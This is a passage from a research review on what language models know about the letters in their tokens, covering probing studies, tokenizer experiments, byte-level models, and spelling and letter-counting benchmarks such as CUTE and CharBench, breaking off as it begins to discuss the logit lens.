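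| Study | What the probe works out from an unseen token's embedding | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and Sasano | Whether the token contains a given letter | 84 percent correct (GPT-J) | 50 percent by guessing |
| Hiraoka and Inui | The first letter | Over 80 percent correct (three models) | Lower for every later letter |
| Hiraoka and Okazaki | The letter at a given position, counting from the start | 51 percent correct (LLaMA2-7B) | 21 percent with Word2Vec |
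| Itzhak and Levy | The whole spelling, with related words removed from training | 17 percent correct (GPT-2 Medium) | 0 percent with random vectors |

The results are compatible. Embeddings contain much information about which letters a token has, less about their positions, and enough to spell the token exactly in only a minority of cases. Hiraoka and Inui title one section "Embeddings do not Know Characters", but their own first-letter result does not support a claim that strong.

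### Newer models

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Phi-4. They wanted to separate the spelling a model stores with a word from information that appears only when someone asks about it. One prompt mentioned a word, such as "cat", in a neutral sentence, and another asked for a property of the word, such as its last letter. They probed the activations at the word in the neutral sentence and at the end of the question, just before the model answered.

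A word's length and the set of letters in it already narrow down its last letter, so the baseline was a simple predictor with only that information. It got the last letter right 55 percent of the time, while the probe on the word's own tokens was right about 86 percent of the time on average. The probe beat the baseline in all 16 models for first letters, last letters and most frequent letters.

Much of this information was in the embeddings before any layer had processed them. The embeddings accounted for 73 percent of the gain over the baseline for the last letter and 82 percent for the most frequent letter, but only a little over half for the first letter. These percentages are shares of a gain, not accuracies, so they do not necessarily contradict Hiraoka and Inui's finding that the first letter is the easiest to recover. The test words also differed, because many of Acharya and colleagues'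 words could consist of several tokens, and a short final token such as "ing" reveals the last letter.

The spelling information stored with a word did not grow reliably with model size. It seemed to in older models, where a probe did much better on GPT-J than on GPT-2. The gains may have levelled off by the size of current small models, or the older and newer results may differ because of the tests used.

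The information at the point where the model answers did grow with size. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the probe for the last letter scored 26 points above the baseline at the answer and 31 points above it at the word. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it scored 43 points above the baseline at the answer and 34 at the word. In larger models, more information about the letter was recoverable at the answer than at the word.

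The increase in accuracy with model size came only from the later layers. At about 10 percent of the network's depth, accuracy rose by a similar amount in models of every size, but a second rise, past the halfway point, was much larger in the larger models. Hiraoka and Inui had found a similar two-stage pattern, but left out models of around 3 billion parameters because they spelled too poorly to study.

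For word length, by contrast, the probe at the word itself recovered almost nothing beyond the baseline. When the prompt gave three example questions with answers and then asked for the length, the probe at the answer position scored 38 points above the baseline. Current models may therefore work out a word's length when a question requires it. Hiraoka and Okazaki did recover length from embeddings, but they used a more powerful kind of probe and tested single tokens.

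Acharya and colleagues did not alter any activations, so their results can't show that a model uses the stored letters when it answers. The results also don't show whether the late signal comes from new computation, from combining a word's tokens, or from converting existing information into a form a simple probe can read. Some of the last-letter score may also come from recognising familiar tokens, because a test word could end in the same token as a training word.

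The largest model in any of these studies has 14 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run the same probes on the biggest commercial models, whose weights are private, and have to judge those models' spelling from their output.

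## Training experiments on where spelling knowledge comes from

Probes can show that a model's embeddings hold information about letters, but not how it got there. Ordinary training combines many clues, including typos, word endings and spelling lessons in web text, and the way the tokenizer splits words. To separate their effects, researchers remove some of these clues from the text or the tokenizer, train new models, and run the same letter probe on each.

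### One sentence in three versions

Sato and Sasano trained nanoGPT, a small open model with 12 layers and 768 activations per position, on about 13 billion tokens of web text. Their length-matched letter probe was right 66.7 percent of the time on the model's embeddings, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe's accuracy was already 61.4 percent at the first of five checkpoints, so the model learned much of this information early in training.

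They then trained the same model on two altered versions of the text. The first replaces each subword in the vocabulary with its own random string, the same one every time. The second replaces every letter with a new random letter at each occurrence, keeping only spaces, capitalization and word lengths. They also repeated all three runs without subwords, making each word a single token.

| Version of the text | The same sentence | Probe accuracy, subword tokens | Probe accuracy, whole-word tokens |
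|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | she dreams she is dreaming | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random string for each subword | wij gkaswd wij da qwmmfans | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| New random letter each time | xwe kmdawa dmj ie dkjrumez | 58.2% | 50.0% |

In the second version, "she" becomes "wij" both times, so a model can still learn how the word is used. But "dreams" and "dreaming" become "gkaswd" and "qwmmfans", which no longer look related. In the third version, "she" becomes "xwe" once and "dmj" once, so the text has no consistent words for a model to learn.

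With whole-word tokens, a model has little information about a word's spelling except how the word is used. The 61.2 percent on normal text therefore shows that a word's use gives some information about its spelling, and the 50.0 percent on both altered texts shows that this link disappears when the strings are random.

Sato and Sasano had expected subword tokens to give 50 percent on the random letters as well. The text contained no words, grammar or spelling rules, so the extra eight points had to come from the tokenizer.

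Surprisingly, the fixed strings gave a lower score than the random letters. A likely reason is that common strings such as "wij" recur often enough to become single tokens, while a tokenizer splits most random words into several pieces, and the splits give some information about their letters. Sato and Sasano attribute the 12.9-point drop from normal text to the lost link between form and meaning. But fixed random strings also remove English spelling patterns, typos and spelled-out words, so the lost link may account for only part of the drop.

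### How the order of merges reveals letters

Byte-pair encoding applies its merge rules in order of priority, and a merge can use up a letter that a later rule would have merged. Sato and Sasano illustrate this with the string "␣abcd", where ␣ is a space. Their two tokenizers have the same rules, except that one ranks b+c above c+d and the other does the reverse.

| Step | b+c ranks above c+d | c+d ranks above b+c |
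|---|---|---|
| Start | ␣ a b c d | ␣ a b c d |
| Join ␣ and a | ␣a b c d | ␣a b c d |
| Apply the higher-ranked rule | ␣a bc d | ␣a b cd |
| Apply the next rule that fits | ␣a bcd | ␣ab cd |

The first tokenizer splits "␣abcd" into "␣a" and "bcd", and the second splits it into "␣ab" and "cd". The first merges b and c so early that a token ending in b, such as "␣ab", rarely comes just before a token starting with c. A model trained to predict the next token makes fewer errors if it learns this pattern. One way to learn it is to give the embeddings of all tokens ending in b a shared component, which a letter probe can detect.

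To test this explanation, Sato and Sasano wrote a tokenizer by hand instead of deriving one from text. Its vocabulary contained all 18,278 strings of one to three lowercase letters, each with and without a leading space, for a total of 36,556 tokens. They shuffled the order of the merge rules within fixed stages, the first of which joins a space to the letter after it. With this tokenizer and the random-letter text, the probe scored 62.4 percent.

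They then replaced each token in the training data with a random token of the same length, keeping any leading space. A sequence such as "␣def, ac, ␣def, ␣qda" might become "␣fda, po, ␣gfs, ␣rer". This removed the pattern of which tokens follow which, and accuracy fell to 50.1 percent.

The results of separate probes for each letter position also fit the explanation. For tokens with a leading space, accuracy was 49.8 percent for the first letter, 54.4 for the second and 90.6 for the third. The first letter always merges with the space before any other merge happens, so it has no effect on where the splits fall. The third letter is next to the following token, and whether the split comes after it depends on how strongly it joins with the letters on either side. For tokens without a leading space, accuracy for the three positions was 73.8, 61.2 and 72.5 percent.

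Sato and Sasano also counted how often token boundaries separated each pair of adjacent letters. Pairs with lower-ranked merge rules were separated more often.

### Spelling rules inside words

English spelling restricts which letters can follow which. The pair "ck" rarely starts a word and usually comes after a short vowel, as in "back" and "pocket". Similar rules apply to "tch" and "dge". So when a tokenizer cuts a word into pieces, the earlier pieces limit what the next one can contain.

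To measure this effect without merge rules, Sato and Sasano cut every word in normal text into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". They compared the result with byte-pair encoding, testing only tokens of up to three letters.

| Tokenizer | Tokens that start a word | Tokens inside a word | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-letter pieces | 50.1% | 80.3% | 68.3% |
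| Byte-pair encoding | 75.3% | 86.2% | 80.4% |

They attribute the 30.2-point difference in the first row to spelling rules, because only tokens inside a word have an earlier piece to limit them. They attribute the 25.2-point difference between the tokenizers at the start of a word to merge rules.

The 50.1 percent is lower than this account predicts. The model has to use "ent" to predict "erp", so spelling rules should also provide information about the first piece. Short words such as "cat" are also complete tokens under this scheme, and whole words reached 61.2 percent in the earlier experiment. Sato and Sasano don't explain why neither clue helped here. The two tokenizers differ in more than their merge rules, since byte-pair encoding keeps common short words and word parts together. The 25.2 points therefore probably overestimate what merge rules contribute.

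### Meaning and grammar

Some letter combinations are associated with a meaning. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" all concern sliding, and "grab", "grasp" and "grip" concern holding. If such words have similar embeddings, a probe that has learned that "slip" and "slide" contain an l could guess that "slope" does too.

Sato and Sasano tested this with whole-word tokens by putting each such group entirely in either the training or the test data. When they probed for l, for example, they kept all the words in which l follows s together. Accuracy fell from 61.2 to 57.3 percent when they grouped words by the preceding letter, and to 57.8 percent when they grouped them by the following one. The groups also separate word endings such as "-ly", so part of the drop may come from grammar.

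One experiment tested the effect of grammar by removing inflections, such as the "-s" of plurals and the "-ed" of past tenses, from the training text. Accuracy fell to 58.2 percent. Also removing endings that form new words, such as "-ful" and "-tion", lowered it to 57.3 percent. The paper compares both figures with the whole-word baseline of 61.2 percent, although it also describes training a byte-pair tokenizer on the processed text. If the models did use subwords, the right baseline would be 66.7 percent and the losses would be more than twice as large.

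*What do tokens know about their characters* tested how well grammatical information alone predicts letters. About 12 percent of English words contain a y, but 85 percent of adverbs do, so a probe that can recognise adverbs has a good chance of guessing the y. A probe for y on GPT-J's embeddings was most confident that the letter appeared in "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically".

In the grammar-only test, the probe received a token's part of speech and its type of name, if any (such as a person), instead of its embedding. The average F1 was 52.3 with labels from spaCy, a standard language-processing library, against 49.7 for a random control. The average rose to 61.2 with labels from a tagger that the team trained on GPT-J's embeddings. With this tagger, the probe did best on s (66.8), y (64.9) and e (62.3), which are common in English endings, and scored only 53.5 on q.

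Results from the second tagger may overstate the role of grammar. The tagger computes a probability for each label from GPT-J's embeddings, so these probabilities could carry some spelling information along with the grammar. Even so, the score of 61.2 is far below that of a probe on the full embeddings, so grammar can explain only part of what GPT-J learned.

### Many ways to split one word

The same team proposed that spelling knowledge could also come from the different ways a tokenizer splits related strings. GPT's tokenizer makes " dictionary" a single token when a space precedes it, but otherwise splits it into "d" and "ictionary". "Dictionaries" becomes "d", "iction" and "aries", or " diction" and "aries" after a space, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". These five strings use eight different tokens.

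A model that predicts text well has to treat these sequences as forms of one word. It could memorise each connection separately, but learning the letters in each token would cover them all and also work for splits it had never seen. The team estimated from a sample of one-sixth of the Pile, a large public text collection, that a long word such as "dictionary" should appear in more than 200 different splits, counting variant forms and misspellings.

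If this account is right, a model should learn more about letters when words are split in more varied ways. The team tested this with CBOW, an older method that learns one vector per token from the tokens around it, on 1.1 billion characters of text. For a chosen share of the words, they replaced GPT-J's usual split with a random one made of valid tokens, so "schematics" might become "schema" and "tics" instead of "sche", "mat" and "ics".

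| Tokenization | Letter probe, average F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole words | 60.6 |
| GPT-J's usual splits | 63.2 |
| Random splits for 5 percent of words | 66.0 |
| Random splits for 10 percent | 65.6 |
| Random splits for 20 percent | 64.2 |
| Random splits for 50 percent | 62.3 |

A little variation helped, but a lot cancelled the gain, probably because the training text was small and each token then appeared less often. The differences were only a few points, though they held up across repeated runs. The team did not train a transformer this way, so the effect on language models is an inference.

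None of these experiments isolates the effect of text that states spellings outright, such as word lists and spelling lessons. Sato and Sasano name this as a limitation. If alphabetical lists were the main source, first letters should be much easier to detect than later ones, but in GPT-J they were only slightly easier to detect than second letters. Other kinds of spelled-out text could still matter, particularly for large models, which train on far more of it than nanoGPT did. The probe on nanoGPT scored 66.7 percent and the one on GPT-J scored 84.0 percent, and the known sources may not account for the difference.

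### Adding the spelling to the embedding

A developer can also give a model the letters directly, as Rabe and colleagues did with their spelling bee embeddings. The embedding of a token t is:

e_bee(t) = ½ [e_tok(t) + e_chars(t)], where e_chars(t) = (1/α) Σ RoPE(e_bᵢ, i), summed over i = 1 to 16.

Here e_tok(t) is the ordinary learned embedding, bᵢ is the token's i-th byte, and e_bᵢ is a learned vector for that byte, from a table with 256 rows. RoPE is the rotation that rotary models use to mark position, applied here to the byte's position inside the token. The constant α scales the summed byte vectors to about the same typical size as e_tok(t). The rotation gives "cat" and "tac" different spelling vectors, which would otherwise be identical.

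The largest model with these embeddings predicted text slightly better than an ordinary model of the same size and did better on two of three letter tasks. With three examples in the prompt, it correctly counted the occurrences of a letter in a word 27.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.6 percent for the ordinary model. It correctly named the letter at a given position 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.3 percent. Neither model reversed any word correctly, and both usually wrote the word forwards.

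These scores are low for a model that receives every letter of most tokens. A sum of letter vectors makes the spelling available, but the later layers still have to learn to use it for counting.

One of the paper's controls also weakens the case that spelling information lowers the loss. Rabe and colleagues shuffled the spelling table, so that each token received the letters of another token chosen at random. In the largest model, the wrong spellings still produced about three-quarters of the gain from the correct ones. Rabe and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Adding a single vector shared by all tokens brought no gain at that size, so the benefit doesn't come just from giving every token something extra. They report results on the letter tasks only for the ordinary model and the model given correct spellings. The improvement in counting on those tasks is much harder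 to explain without real letters.

### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models have no subword vocabulary. They read text as UTF-8, the standard encoding that stores each English letter as one byte, so the network receives "cat" as c, a and t. A subword token covers about four and a half bytes of English on average, so a byte-level model has to process several times as many positions for the same text.

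*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reduced this computation by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. A small byte model estimates the uncertainty of the next byte as the entropy H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the probability of byte v. A new patch starts wherever H exceeds a threshold. When the name "George R.R. Martin" appears in a sentence about *Game of Thrones*, the G and the first e are hard to predict, but the rest is easy. The G therefore forms its own patch, and the e starts another that runs to the end of the name. A few light layers combine each patch's bytes into one representation, a large transformer processes the patches, and a few more light layers turn its output back into bytes.

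The team at Meta compared an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind with a model that had the same size and training budget but used Llama 3's tokenizer. They tested both on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and of changes to letters and words.

| CUTE task | Subword model | Byte Latent Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| Replace a letter | 0.4% | 48.7% |
| Swap two letters | 2.6% | 11.5% |
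| Delete a letter | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| Insert a letter | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| All tasks | 27.5% | 54.1% |

The subword model's 1.1 percent on spelling is probably due more to the prompt than to the model. LLaMA3-8B spelled nearly all of its tokens correctly in Hiraoka and Inui's test, and Pagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that subword models might do better with other prompts. The byte model's scores are more puzzling, because it could spell almost any word but could rarely insert or swap letters.

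Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, attribute weak spelling in byte-level models to patches, the groups of bytes that some of these models process as single units. They trained small models from scratch, then trained them further on CUTE examples. Some models processed bytes in every layer, and others processed only whole words in the middle layers. With 12 layers, the all-byte model scored 94.0 percent, and a model with ten word-level middle layers scored 0.0 percent. Letting those ten layers use attention between bytes raised the score to 64.0 percent, while applying only their feed-forward steps to every byte raised it to 1.4 percent. A model whose attention can reach only whole words in most layers has few chances to find a particular letter.

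The gap on CUTE examples narrowed in 24-layer models with about 400 million parameters, where the all-byte model scored 97.5 percent and the layout closest to the Byte Latent Transformer scored 92.0 percent. When CUTE examples made up only 1 percent of the further training, the all-byte model scored 55.8 percent, and an ordinary subword model beat the layout closest to the Byte Latent Transformer by 33.1 to 17.8 percent. Alternating byte and word layers was a useful compromise, since one such model scored 44.3 percent on the same test and trained about twice as fast as the all-byte model.

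In earlier work, Edman and Fraser found that ordinary subword models scored close to 100 percent on Amharic letter tasks, although they had almost no Amharic training data. These models' tokenizers typically have no merges for the Amharic script and fall back on single bytes, so the models in effect process Amharic byte by byte.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained plain byte transformers without patches, ranging from 200 million to 3 billion parameters, and subword models of matching size. They fine-tuned both on a mix that included CUTE-style tasks. The smallest byte model averaged 99.2 percent on CUTE and the largest 99.9 percent, while the largest subword model averaged 80.8 percent. The subword models did much better when the tasks used random strings instead of real words.

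| CUTE task, 3-billion-parameter models | Subword, real words | Subword, random strings | Byte, real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Delete a letter | 41.1% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Insert a letter | 31.5% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Replace a letter | 32.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Swap two letters | 18.0% | 89.5% | 100.0% |

A random string such as "bdj" matches few merge rules, so the tokenizer presumably breaks it into single letters or very short pieces. The subword model can then swap its letters. The model has learned to swap letters, but it can't reliably do so inside a longer token.

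The byte models also grouped bytes into something like tokens. When a 1-billion-parameter model copied a phrase with the spaces removed, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of the original words. Wang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over groups of about four bytes in 7 of its 28 layers, without retraining it, and its scores on other tasks stayed close to normal. The same change greatly lowered the subword model's scores in almost every set of layers they tried.

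At equal size, the byte models also predicted text better and answered slightly more general questions correctly, 58.6 against 56.8 percent for the largest pair. But they did several times as much computing for the same text. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of model with the same amount of computing, the subword models had the lower loss. Running a subword model's layers four times also closed most of the gap in loss, so the byte models' general advantage probably comes more from the extra computing than from seeing individual letters.

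## Spelling and letter-counting tests

By 2024, "How many r's are in strawberry?" had become a popular trick question for language models. The answer is three, but even the largest models kept answering two. The usual explanation, given by Barolo, is that the model never receives the word as a sequence of letters. Rabe and colleagues add that GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens across 16 ways of writing the word, such as with a capital letter or a bracket in front.

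Tokenization hides letters from models, but this only partly explains their errors on spelling and letter-counting tests. As the explanation predicts, models often do better on strings that the tokenizer breaks into small pieces. But they can also spell most common words, and they miscount lists of whole words even when each word arrives as a separate token.

### Spelling and editing in CUTE

Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024), in *CUTE*, tested 13 open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters on spelling and on tasks that make use of a spelling, such as deleting a letter. Each prompt gave four worked examples and then a question, in most letter tasks about a common English word. Many of the letter tasks have a twin that uses whole words. A model that passes the word version and fails the letter version has understood the instruction but can't apply it to letters. *StochasTok* (2025) gives examples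 of most of the 14 kinds of question:

| Task | Question about letters | Question about words |
|---|---|---|
| Contains | Is there a "c" in "there"? (No) | Is there "the" in "the sky is blue"? (Yes) |
| Delete | Delete every "e" in "there" (thr) | Delete every "the" in "the sky is blue" (sky is blue) |
| Swap | Swap "t" and "r" in "there" (rhete) | Swap "the" and "is" in "the sky is blue" (is sky the blue) |

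The models spelled words very well. They did much worse at deciding whether a word contains a given letter, although anyone who can spell "there" can check it for a c. They were also much worse at swapping and inserting letters than at swapping and inserting words. In one letter insertion task, for example, adding a b after every e in "there" gives "thebreb". Command-R+, which has 104 billion parameters, scored 72.8 points lower on inserting letters than on inserting words. It got 72 percent of letter deletions right, but the test used only the 1,000 most frequent words. Most of the models were also no better than chance at judging which of two words is closer in spelling to a third, such as whether "glad" or "apply" is closer to "happy".

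Edman and colleagues suspect that the models spelled well because their training data contained similar exercises. If so, a model could produce "t h e r e" as a learned reply to a spelling request without being able to use those letters for anything else.

They also replaced the words with random strings of consonants such as "fxqg", which rarely have a token of their own, so the average token covered 1.6 characters instead of 5.4. The models did at least as well as before on every letter task except inverse spelling (joining separate letters into a word), where they occasionally filled in vowels, turning "c q n r w" into "conquer".

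Wang and colleagues compared subword models with byte models on questions about whether a word contains a given letter. Even after extra training on such tasks, the largest subword model answered only 78.6 percent correctly, where guessing would score 50 percent. If it guessed on the questions it couldn't answer, it could answer about 57 percent without guessing.

### Counting and finding letters in CharBench

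*CharBench*, unlike CUTE, tests how often a letter occurs in a word and where it stands. It has two tasks of each kind, built from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. The prompt tells the model to reply with only a number, which keeps it from writing out the spelling first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the seven models and the average for all seven. Positions start from zero.

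| Task | Example | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | "s" in "mississippi" (4) | 89.5 | 81.2 | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" (5) | 65.5 | 44.8 | 30.6 | 48.0 |
| Find the first occurrence | "e" in "cheese" (2) | 64.7 | 54.2 | 20.8 | 43.6 |
| Find the last occurrence | "n" in "cinnamon" (7) | 63.1 | 41.0 | 15.9 | 32.4 |

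The strawberry question is an example of the easiest of these tasks, counting single letters. Larger models didn't always do better at it. Mistral-7B was more accurate than Llama-3.3-70B, which has ten times as many parameters and scored 61.9 percent.

The *CharBench* team then looked for properties of the questions that went with wrong answers. They scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and calculated how strongly this score correlated with each property. For counting one letter, they found:

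| Property of the question | Average correlation, seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| True number of occurrences | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Word length | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Characters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Errors followed the true count more closely than the number of tokens in all of the seven models except Llama-3.3-70B. Even the true count is a weak predictor. It accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in right and wrong answers (the squared correlation), compared with 0.2 percent for the number of tokens.

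These figures do not rule out tokenization as a cause of the errors. Longer words tend to be harder and to have more tokens. But among words of the same length, those with more tokens have shorter tokens, which hide less of the spelling. The two effects could cancel and leave a correlation near zero between token count and accuracy.

The link between accuracy and the true count also has more than one possible cause. Suppose a model finds each occurrence of a letter 90 percent of the time and correctly counts the ones it finds. It will be right 90 percent of the time when there is one occurrence, 81 percent when there are two and 73 percent when there are three. It will also count too low on average, which is what the team observed overall.

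A model that always answers "1" would produce the same pattern without reading any letters. On a test where the answer is 1 for 60 percent of the questions, 2 for 30 percent and 3 for 10 percent, it would score 60 percent, and the correlation between answering correctly and the true count would be −0.91. None of the seven models had a correlation near −0.91, but occasionally falling back on a small number would also make the correlation more negative.

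Tokenization mattered more when models had to locate a letter. The length of the token containing the letter was the property most closely associated with GPT-4o's errors, with correlations of −0.25 for first occurrences and −0.26 for last ones. This fits the probing studies, which found that embeddings hold more information about which letters a token contains than about their order.

### Word length and the number of tokens

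Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) argue in *SyntaxBench* that tokenization has a strong effect. They tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on English words and on random strings with the same distribution of lengths. One task was to count the characters in a string. Without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, the models were right for 97.7 percent of English words that were a single token and 46.2 percent of those with six or more tokens. They did better on random strings than on English words at every token count where both occurred.

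Neither comparison separates the effect of token count from the effect of length in characters. A six-token word is usually longer than a one-token word. English text in this benchmark averaged 3.2 characters per token and random strings averaged 1.9, so an English word would typically be longer than a random string with the same number of tokens. The one-token words were also the easiest, although tokenization hides their letters most thoroughly.

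Comparing all the English words with all the random strings is fairer, since their lengths match in five of the benchmark's six tasks. Larni and colleagues made this comparison for each of the 197 usable combinations of model, task and prompt setting. The difference was significant in 25, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. So splitting text into smaller pieces does help, but the effect appeared in only about one combination in eight, partly because many models were already close to perfect.

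### Counting items in plain view

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open models to count the items in a list rather than the letters in a word. Each model received the same 1,300 prompts, with bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists contained common words such as "apple" and "table". Others contained random strings, which the tokenizers split into about four times as many tokens per item.

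Every model counted the random strings more accurately than the common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if splitting caused the errors. Accuracy rose from 70 to 92 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 43 to 54 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. Ait Hou and colleagues point out that the random strings are also more distinctive than common words, so the experiment rules out only the simple claim that more tokens make counting harder. It also provides little evidence about letters inside a token, because a model can count list items without knowing how any of them is spelled.

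Letters being hidden inside tokens can't explain the pattern of errors. Qwen2.5-32B was right every time with ten common words in the list, but only 5 percent of the time with eleven, when its wrong answers tended towards 12. Llama-3.1-70B usually counted too low, while OLMo-2-32B's errors were concentrated on a few middling numbers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, likewise found that tokenization accounted for none of the errors five small models made when counting how often a word was repeated.

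### Four reasons for a wrong count

A model can miscount the r's in a word because it hasn't learned the word's letters, because it has learned them but doesn't retrieve them for this question, because it loses count, or because it gives a habitual answer without counting. All four can produce the same wrong answer, such as "two", so telling them apart takes further questions.

| Reason | Test | Result that points to this reason |
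|---|---|---|
| The letters are unknown | Ask only for the spelling; separately, type the letters with spaces between them and ask for the count | The spelling is wrong, but the count from the typed letters is right |
| The letters are known but not retrieved | Ask for the count directly; separately, ask for the spelling first and then the count; also type the letters apart | The spelling and the count from typed letters are right, but the direct count is wrong |
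| The counting goes wrong | Type the letters apart, or ask for the number of items in a list | The count is wrong although everything to be counted is visible |
| The answer is a habit | Change the word so that the true count changes, and ask about many words | The answer doesn't change, or one number dominates |

Except in the smallest or weakest models, miscounted letters in common words are unlikely to result from the model not knowing the spelling. In Hiraoka and Inui's test, LLaMA3-8B spelled nearly every word correctly, but Amber got about two in five wrong. Not knowing the spelling can therefore still explain errors in particular models, and it probably does so more often for rare and long tokens.

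The most familiar remedy is to ask the model to spell the word first, which can help in two ways. It puts the letters into the context as separate tokens, and it lets the model keep a running count. The list study shows that the running count can help a lot by itself. The items there were already visible, yet telling the model to list them before answering raised accuracy to between 97 and 100 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-2-32B. The test for retrieval therefore also needs a version in which the person asking types the letters.

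Published reasoning traces show models miscounting letters even after writing them out. In one trace from *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), the model first misspells "strawberry" with nine letters. It then spells the word correctly but still counts nine, and it reaches ten only when it writes a number after each letter. Throughout, it keeps returning to the idea that the word has eight letters.

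*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) includes a trace in which the model seems to answer more from habit. Asked about "strawberrry", with an extra r, the model lists all eleven letters and correctly finds r's at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10. It then considers whether the user meant "strawberry", spells that correctly letter by letter, and states that it has two r's. It had just found four r's in the version with one extra, so it should have concluded that the ordinary word has three. The "two" most likely comes from text the model saw in training.

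A model can also give most of its answers out of habit. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 counted letters correctly close to 33 percent of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models gave one fixed number for the great majority of words, usually "1". The Llama models spread their answers almost evenly across the possible counts, regardless of the word.

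Ordinary test scores can hide this kind of behaviour. Acharya and colleagues compared their probes for letter counts with simple predictors that used only a word's length, which letters it contains and the letter being counted. The probes outperformed these predictors only after the team chose words for which these clues didn't help. A model answering questions could use the same clues, since a long word is more likely to repeat a letter, and an e is more likely to occur twice than a q.

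A single question is even less reliable. Rabe and colleagues asked their largest models how many r's are in "strawberry". The ordinary model answered 2, and the one with spelling bee embeddings correctly answered 3, although it got most of the questions in their counting benchmark wrong.

### How current models perform

Performance on the simpler tests has improved greatly since CUTE. In 2024, most models could not tell whether a word contained a given letter, but by 2026 several models in SyntaxBench did this almost perfectly. Larger models also do better. With four worked examples, versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters gave the correct length of a string 69.8, 88.0 and 95.8 percent of the time.

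Most of these models still do poorly on tasks that need many exact steps. One such task is finding the edit distance between two strings, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got 89 percent right, but no other model scored above 43 percent. Another task is finding the characters between two numbered positions in a text of 200 to 500 words, where the best score was 6.75 percent.

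Reasoning modes help with some letter tasks and not with others. For words of six or more tokens, models in SyntaxBench gave the right length 75 percent of the time with reasoning and 46.2 percent without it, although the two groups don't contain exactly the same models. Qwen3.6-27B was less accurate at recognising palindromes with reasoning (88.6 percent) than without it (95.2 percent). Training a model to reason also doesn't ensure that it will count accurately. In the list study, a version of Qwen trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted only 45 percent of the lists of common words correctly.

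There is less evidence on commercial models. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, gave a letter-counting task to six of them, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models did better with reasoning set to high than with it off. But the paper is about how AI agents shop online, and the team used the task only to check that the reasoning setting had an effect. The results don't measure how often such models miscount in everyday use, where they may also be able to run code to count the letters.

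Rabe and colleagues collected examples of failures in leading commercial models on 16 November 2025. By then the best models answered the original strawberry question correctly, but ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still failed on small variants. Gemini, for instance, failed on a version with an extra r in "strawberry" and an added parenthesis. Other examples used made-up or misspelled words.

These screenshots are hand-picked. Rabe and colleagues report that they selected them from a few attempts and that such failures weren't hard to find, but they don't give the number of attempts, so the examples can't yield an error rate. The screenshots show that a model could, at least some of the time, answer the famous question correctly and a very similar one incorrectly.

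The paper also includes screenshots from 7 January 2026 as evidence that developers had explicitly trained recent models on the question. That is plausible, and it would explain why models began answering the original correctly before its variants. The models may also have learned the answer without special effort by developers, because by then the question and its answer were all over the web. Either way, the original question was no longer a useful test of whether a model can count letters.

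### What a wrong count says about self-knowledge

The number of r's in "strawberry" is a fact about an English word, and a model could learn it from a web page without knowing anything about itself. The question involves self-knowledge only because the model receives the word as tokens and must know which letters they stand for to work out the answer.

A wrong letter count is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the letters in its tokens. Models spell most common words correctly, and they also miscount lists whose items are fully visible. When a model miscounts the letters in a common word, the cause is therefore more often a failure to retrieve the letters, a counting error or habit. Misspellings of particular tokens are much better evidence, and so are errors in locating letters, which became more frequent as tokens got longer.

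Letter counts are even weaker evidence of whether a model knows that it reads tokens. Writing about language models often covers tokenization, so a model can explain it fluently and still answer "two". Stronger evidence would be a model spelling a word out before counting because it can't see the letters in its input. The models in the two traces above do spell first, but people count that way too, and their written solutions are in the training data.

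## What happens inside a model as it counts

A model that answers "1" to nearly every letter-counting question may never have counted anything, or it may have the right number in its activations and still produce the wrong one. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from test scores, so they have looked for the count inside the network. They can usually recover it with a probe, but finding out whether the model uses it is harder.

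### Methods besides probing

The logit lens applies a model's output matrix, which normally turns the final activations into token scores, to the activations of an earlier layer. This gives the answer the model would produce if the remaining layers did nothing.

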